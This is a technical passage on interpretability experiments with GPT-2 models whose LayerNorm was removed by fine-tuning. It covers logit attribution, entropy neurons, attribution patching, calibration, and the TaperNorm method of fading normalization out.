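The small loss gaps between LN-free and ordinary models don't justify freezing the scale in every experiment on an ordinary model. Freezing hides the effect of entropy neurons, and an LN-free model can reach nearly the same loss without that effect. This weakens Heimersheim's argument that the LN-free model's good performance makes it less likely that freezing hides important behaviour.

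### Direct logit attribution becomes exact

For all three models, Baroni and colleagues compared a head's direct logit attribution with the effect of deleting the head and recomputing the normalization scale. The average difference, as a share of the average effect, was 49% in GPT-2 Small, 58% in the fine-tuned control and 0% in the LN-free model.

A small change in scale can cause an error of about half. If a head contributes 0.2 to a logit of 10, a scale ratio of 1.007 is enough.

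The 0% follows from algebra. With a constant scale, the effect of deleting a component c is

W·x/S̄ − W·(x − c)/S̄ = W·c/S̄

which is exactly the component's attribution. Any LN-free model would give 0%, even if fine-tuning had completely changed what its heads do. The result therefore tells us nothing new about the heads of the original GPT-2, and the attributions in the LN-free model are not necessarily better estimates of the original's effects.

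The 0% is still useful for checking that the software has loaded the model correctly. To make the 2024 model load as an ordinary GPT-2, Heimersheim left the LayerNorm code in place but set its small constant ε to 10¹². The divisor is then about a million for every token, whatever the residual, and larger gains compensate for it. TransformerLens overwrites ε when it loads a model, so the loading code has to set it again or the normalization will come back. An experimenter can detect this mistake by deleting a few heads and checking whether the attributions match the effects.

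### Entropy neurons lose their effect

The experiment on entropy neurons is more informative about the original model. For each model size, Baroni and colleagues found the same top entropy neurons in the original, the control and the LN-free version. In GPT-2 Medium, the top three were neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 of the last layer. They set each to its average activation on 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile and measured the change in loss.

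Ablating any of the three neurons changed the original model's loss, and neuron 3144 had the largest effect. This effect disappeared in the LN-free model. Ablating all three together lowered the original model's entropy by more than 3% but changed its loss by only 0.1%. Neither changed measurably in the LN-free model.

This also follows partly from algebra. With a constant scale, neurons that write into the effective null space have almost no way to affect the output. The experiment also showed that fine-tuning did not turn these neurons to other directions. Their output weights kept the same unusual pattern, so the loss of their effect can be attributed to the loss of the varying scale.

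Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened the neurons considerably in the control, which kept its normalizations, so only the further drop from the control to the LN-free model can be attributed to removing them. The team suspects that the training settings weakened the control's neurons, and notes that fine-tuning slightly reduced the effective null space of the smaller models, but has no firm explanation.

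The neurons also matter less in larger models. Baroni and colleagues found that the top three in the original GPT-2 XL had about a tenth of the effect of the top three in GPT-2 Small, and in the opposite direction. They suggest that GPT-2 XL has a less clearly defined null space. Removing LN therefore loses less of this kind of confidence regulation at the XL size than at the smaller sizes.

### Attribution patching is no more accurate

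Researchers had blamed normalization for much of the error in attribution patching. The team tested this on 480 prompts from the task used in the backup-head experiments. They patched the residual stream before each layer and compared attribution patching's estimates with the true effects.

The LN-free model had a slightly larger error than the control on average. The mean improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so the difference is small compared with the variation between layers. If normalization caused most of the error, the LN-free model should have had a much smaller error than the control.

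Every patch in this experiment passed through at least one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. The team concludes that the nonlinearities in these layers are the main source of error. The result does not apply to patches at the final residual, because the logits in an LN-free model are a linear function of that residual. Attribution patching of a logit difference would be exact for those patches.

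### Overconfidence

Removing normalization made the models' confidence less reliable. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 in the original to 2.53 in the LN-free model. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first value as 0.0019, but gives an interval of 0.018 to 0.020.)

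The failure of the entropy neurons seems to explain little of the LN-free model's higher loss. Several of these neurons normally make the model less confident, and ablating the top three in the GPT-2 Small control lowered its entropy to about 2.785, the same as the LN-free model's. But the control's loss was still about 0.06 nats lower, which is nearly the whole gap between the two models on the filtered Pile.

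Disabling three neurons reproduces the LN-free model's average confidence but not its mistakes, so the two models must differ in which predictions they are confident about. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence has other causes too. One possibility they raise is that, without normalization, attention and feed-forward layers receive inputs that vary more in size, which could make them worse at estimating uncertainty.

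Fine-tuning itself can also make a model more confident. In GPT-2 XL, the control was the most confident, with an entropy of 2.358, compared with 2.381 for the LN-free model and 2.396 for the original. Calibration error was 0.022 for both the control and the original, and 0.025 for the LN-free model. Fine-tuning may therefore explain part of the fall in entropy in GPT-2 Medium, but a comparison with the original alone can't show how much.

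### Has the computation moved?

An LN-free model avoids the confound of varying scale but introduces another, because fine-tuning may have changed how the model works. For example, the length of the residual at the first token stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer of the LN-free model. In the original GPT-2 Medium, it grows from about 500 to about 3,600, mostly because of the attention in layer 3. The same happens in the control.

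Attention also changed, but less. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. The change in length also appeared in models trained without the extra loss, so the loss is not its only cause.

In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, Heimersheim expected many of GPT-2's mechanisms, but not all, to survive such brief training. The main aim was to give researchers a model that is almost as good as GPT-2 and easier to understand, which doesn't require the two models to match. A researcher who wants to know what a direction does in the original GPT-2 needs evidence that the direction still does the same thing in the LN-free version.

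In an ordinary model, the final normalization discards the length of the final residual. In an LN-free model, doubling that length doubles the differences between logits, so confidence can depend directly on it, and fine-tuning encourages this dependence.

### Testing one direction in three models

The best way to use an LN-free model is alongside the original and the control. An experimenter could test one output direction as follows:

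1. Find the direction in all three models. A neuron keeps its layer and number, so the experimenter can compare its output weights directly. A direction defined by the unembedding has to be calculated again for each model, because fine-tuning changes the unembedding too.
2. Run the same texts through each model and record the direction's average coefficient and its footprint.
3. Remove the direction from the final residual. In the original and the control, calculate the logits with the scale frozen and with it recomputed. The LN-free model has only one result.
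4. Compare the changes in the centred logits, both in absolute terms and as a share of the original logit. The second comparison matters because the LN-free model may have larger logits overall.
5. Repeat all this with random neurons or directions, to see how much fine-tuning changes an ordinary direction.

The table shows four possible results, with invented numbers for the centred logit of one token.

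| Original, recomputed | Original, frozen | Control, frozen | LN-free | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | −0.67 | −0.65 | −0.66 | The direction promotes the token, and rescaling hid half of this |
| +0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | The direction acts only through the scale |
| −0.33 | −0.67 | −0.65 | −0.10 | Removing normalization changed the direction's role |
| −0.33 | −0.67 | −0.10 | −0.10 | Fine-tuning changed the direction's role |

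The experiment on entropy neurons followed most of this design. It used the same neurons in all three models but did not include a run with the scale frozen. Freezing the scale in the control would have shown whether the small remaining effect there also depended on the scale.

For an edit to the final residual, running the original model with a frozen scale already measures the footprint exactly and requires no training. The LN-free model only adds a check that the direction has the same role in a network without the varying scale. It is more useful for edits in earlier layers, because its layers were fine-tuned with constant divisors. An ablation may still give those layers unusual inputs, but freezing the normalization is no longer another source of them.

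### Fading the normalizations out together

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, describe a gentler way to remove normalization. Their method, TaperNorm, replaces each normalization with a mixture of the old operation and a constant rescaling. For RMSNorm, the mixture is

g · γ ⊙ x / S + (1 − g) · a · γ′ ⊙ x

where a is a constant and γ′ is a new gain that starts as a copy of γ. At first g is 1, so the model normalizes as usual. During training, g falls smoothly to 0 for all the chosen normalizations at once. The method sets a so that the two parts of the mixture agree as closely as possible when the fading begins.

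The team fine-tuned two versions of each of the four GPT-2 models, fading out only the normalizations inside the network in one and the final normalization as well in the other. The table shows how much each version's loss on OpenWebText exceeds that of Baroni and colleagues' controls.

| Model | Removed one at a time (Baroni and colleagues) | Inner normalizations faded out | All normalizations faded out |
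|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | +0.07 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| GPT-2 Medium | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.05 |

Neither fading out all the normalizations nor removing them one at a time is better at every model size. For GPT-2 XL, fading them all out gave a loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile, while removing them one at a time gave 130.2, so an LN-free model of this size doesn't have to fail on that dataset.

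A model that keeps only its final normalization still has the confound, but it could help isolate the final scale. An edit in an early layer of such a model passes through only one normalization, which an experimenter can freeze without giving any nonlinear layer an abnormal input.

### What the final normalization does during training

Kanavalau and colleagues also found that the final normalization is harder to remove than the others because it stops a model from lowering its loss just by making its logits larger.

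Suppose training multiplies the final residual by a factor t slightly above 1. With the final normalization in place, the logits stay the same, apart from the tiny effect of ε, so the loss doesn't change. Without it, all the logits grow by the factor t, and the loss changes at the rate

Σ pᵢ zᵢ − z_y

where z_y is the logit of the correct token and the sum is the average logit, weighted by probability. In the earlier example with logits of 4, 2 and 0, the average is 3.70. If "red" is correct, the rate is 3.70 − 4 = −0.30, so a longer residual gives a lower loss. Doubling the logits would lower the loss from 0.14 to 0.02, although the model would rank the tokens exactly as before.

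Kanavalau and colleagues prove that the rate is negative whenever the correct token has the highest logit, and they call the resulting growth "logit chasing". When another token has the highest logit, the rate can be positive. If "green" were correct, the rate would be 3.70 − 2 = +1.70, and training would shorten the residual. For a perfectly calibrated model, the positive and negative rates cancel on average, so the proof alone does not show that logits will keep growing over a whole dataset.

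The evidence that the logits do grow comes from small models with 1 to 30 million parameters, which the team trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. When the team faded out the final normalization and put nothing in its place, the logits grew rapidly. Adding a loss term λ(S − S*)², where S* is a fixed target for the scale S, largely stopped the growth, and the models without any normalization ended with a loss 0.8–1.8% above that of ordinary models. One training run, which the team left out of the average, had an unusually high loss, so removing the final normalization remains somewhat fragile even with the added term.

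Logit chasing might help explain why the LN-free models of Baroni and colleagues are overconfident. Their extra loss penalizes differences in scale between tokens but sets no target scale. It would be zero if all tokens had the same scale, however large, so fine-tuning could make the model more confident by lengthening every residual. Kanavalau and colleagues point out this difference between the two losses, but they did not test whether a fixed target makes the GPT-2 models better calibrated. Logit chasing also can't explain the low entropy of the GPT-2 XL control, which kept its final normalization.

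### Newer models

Apart from the small TinyStories models, the published LN-free models from both teams are versions of GPT-2. Baroni and colleagues adapted their code to Pythia but ran out of time to finish. Their slides for ICLR in April 2026 still listed three open questions, which were whether removing LN works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia, why LN-free models are overconfident, and what makes the training unstable.

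The RMSNorm in most newer models should not be an obstacle, but massive activations could be more of one. A constant can replace the normalization scale well only if the scale varies little between tokens, and a few huge coordinates can make some residuals many times longer than others. Kanavalau and colleagues did not test their method on models with such large outliers.

Models trained without normalization from the start can still contain a nonlinearity that distorts ablation results. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces each normalization layer with Dynamic Tanh, which multiplies every coordinate by a learned factor and squashes extreme values. It has no divisor shared by all coordinates, so deleting one coordinate leaves the others unchanged, but the squashing is nonlinear. If two components each add 1 to a coordinate and the learned factor is 1, the output is 0.96, while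 one component alone gives 0.76. Deleting either component therefore lowers the output by only 0.20. Direct logit attribution would not be exact in such a model, and ablating one of the two components would understate its importance, even though no scale has changed.
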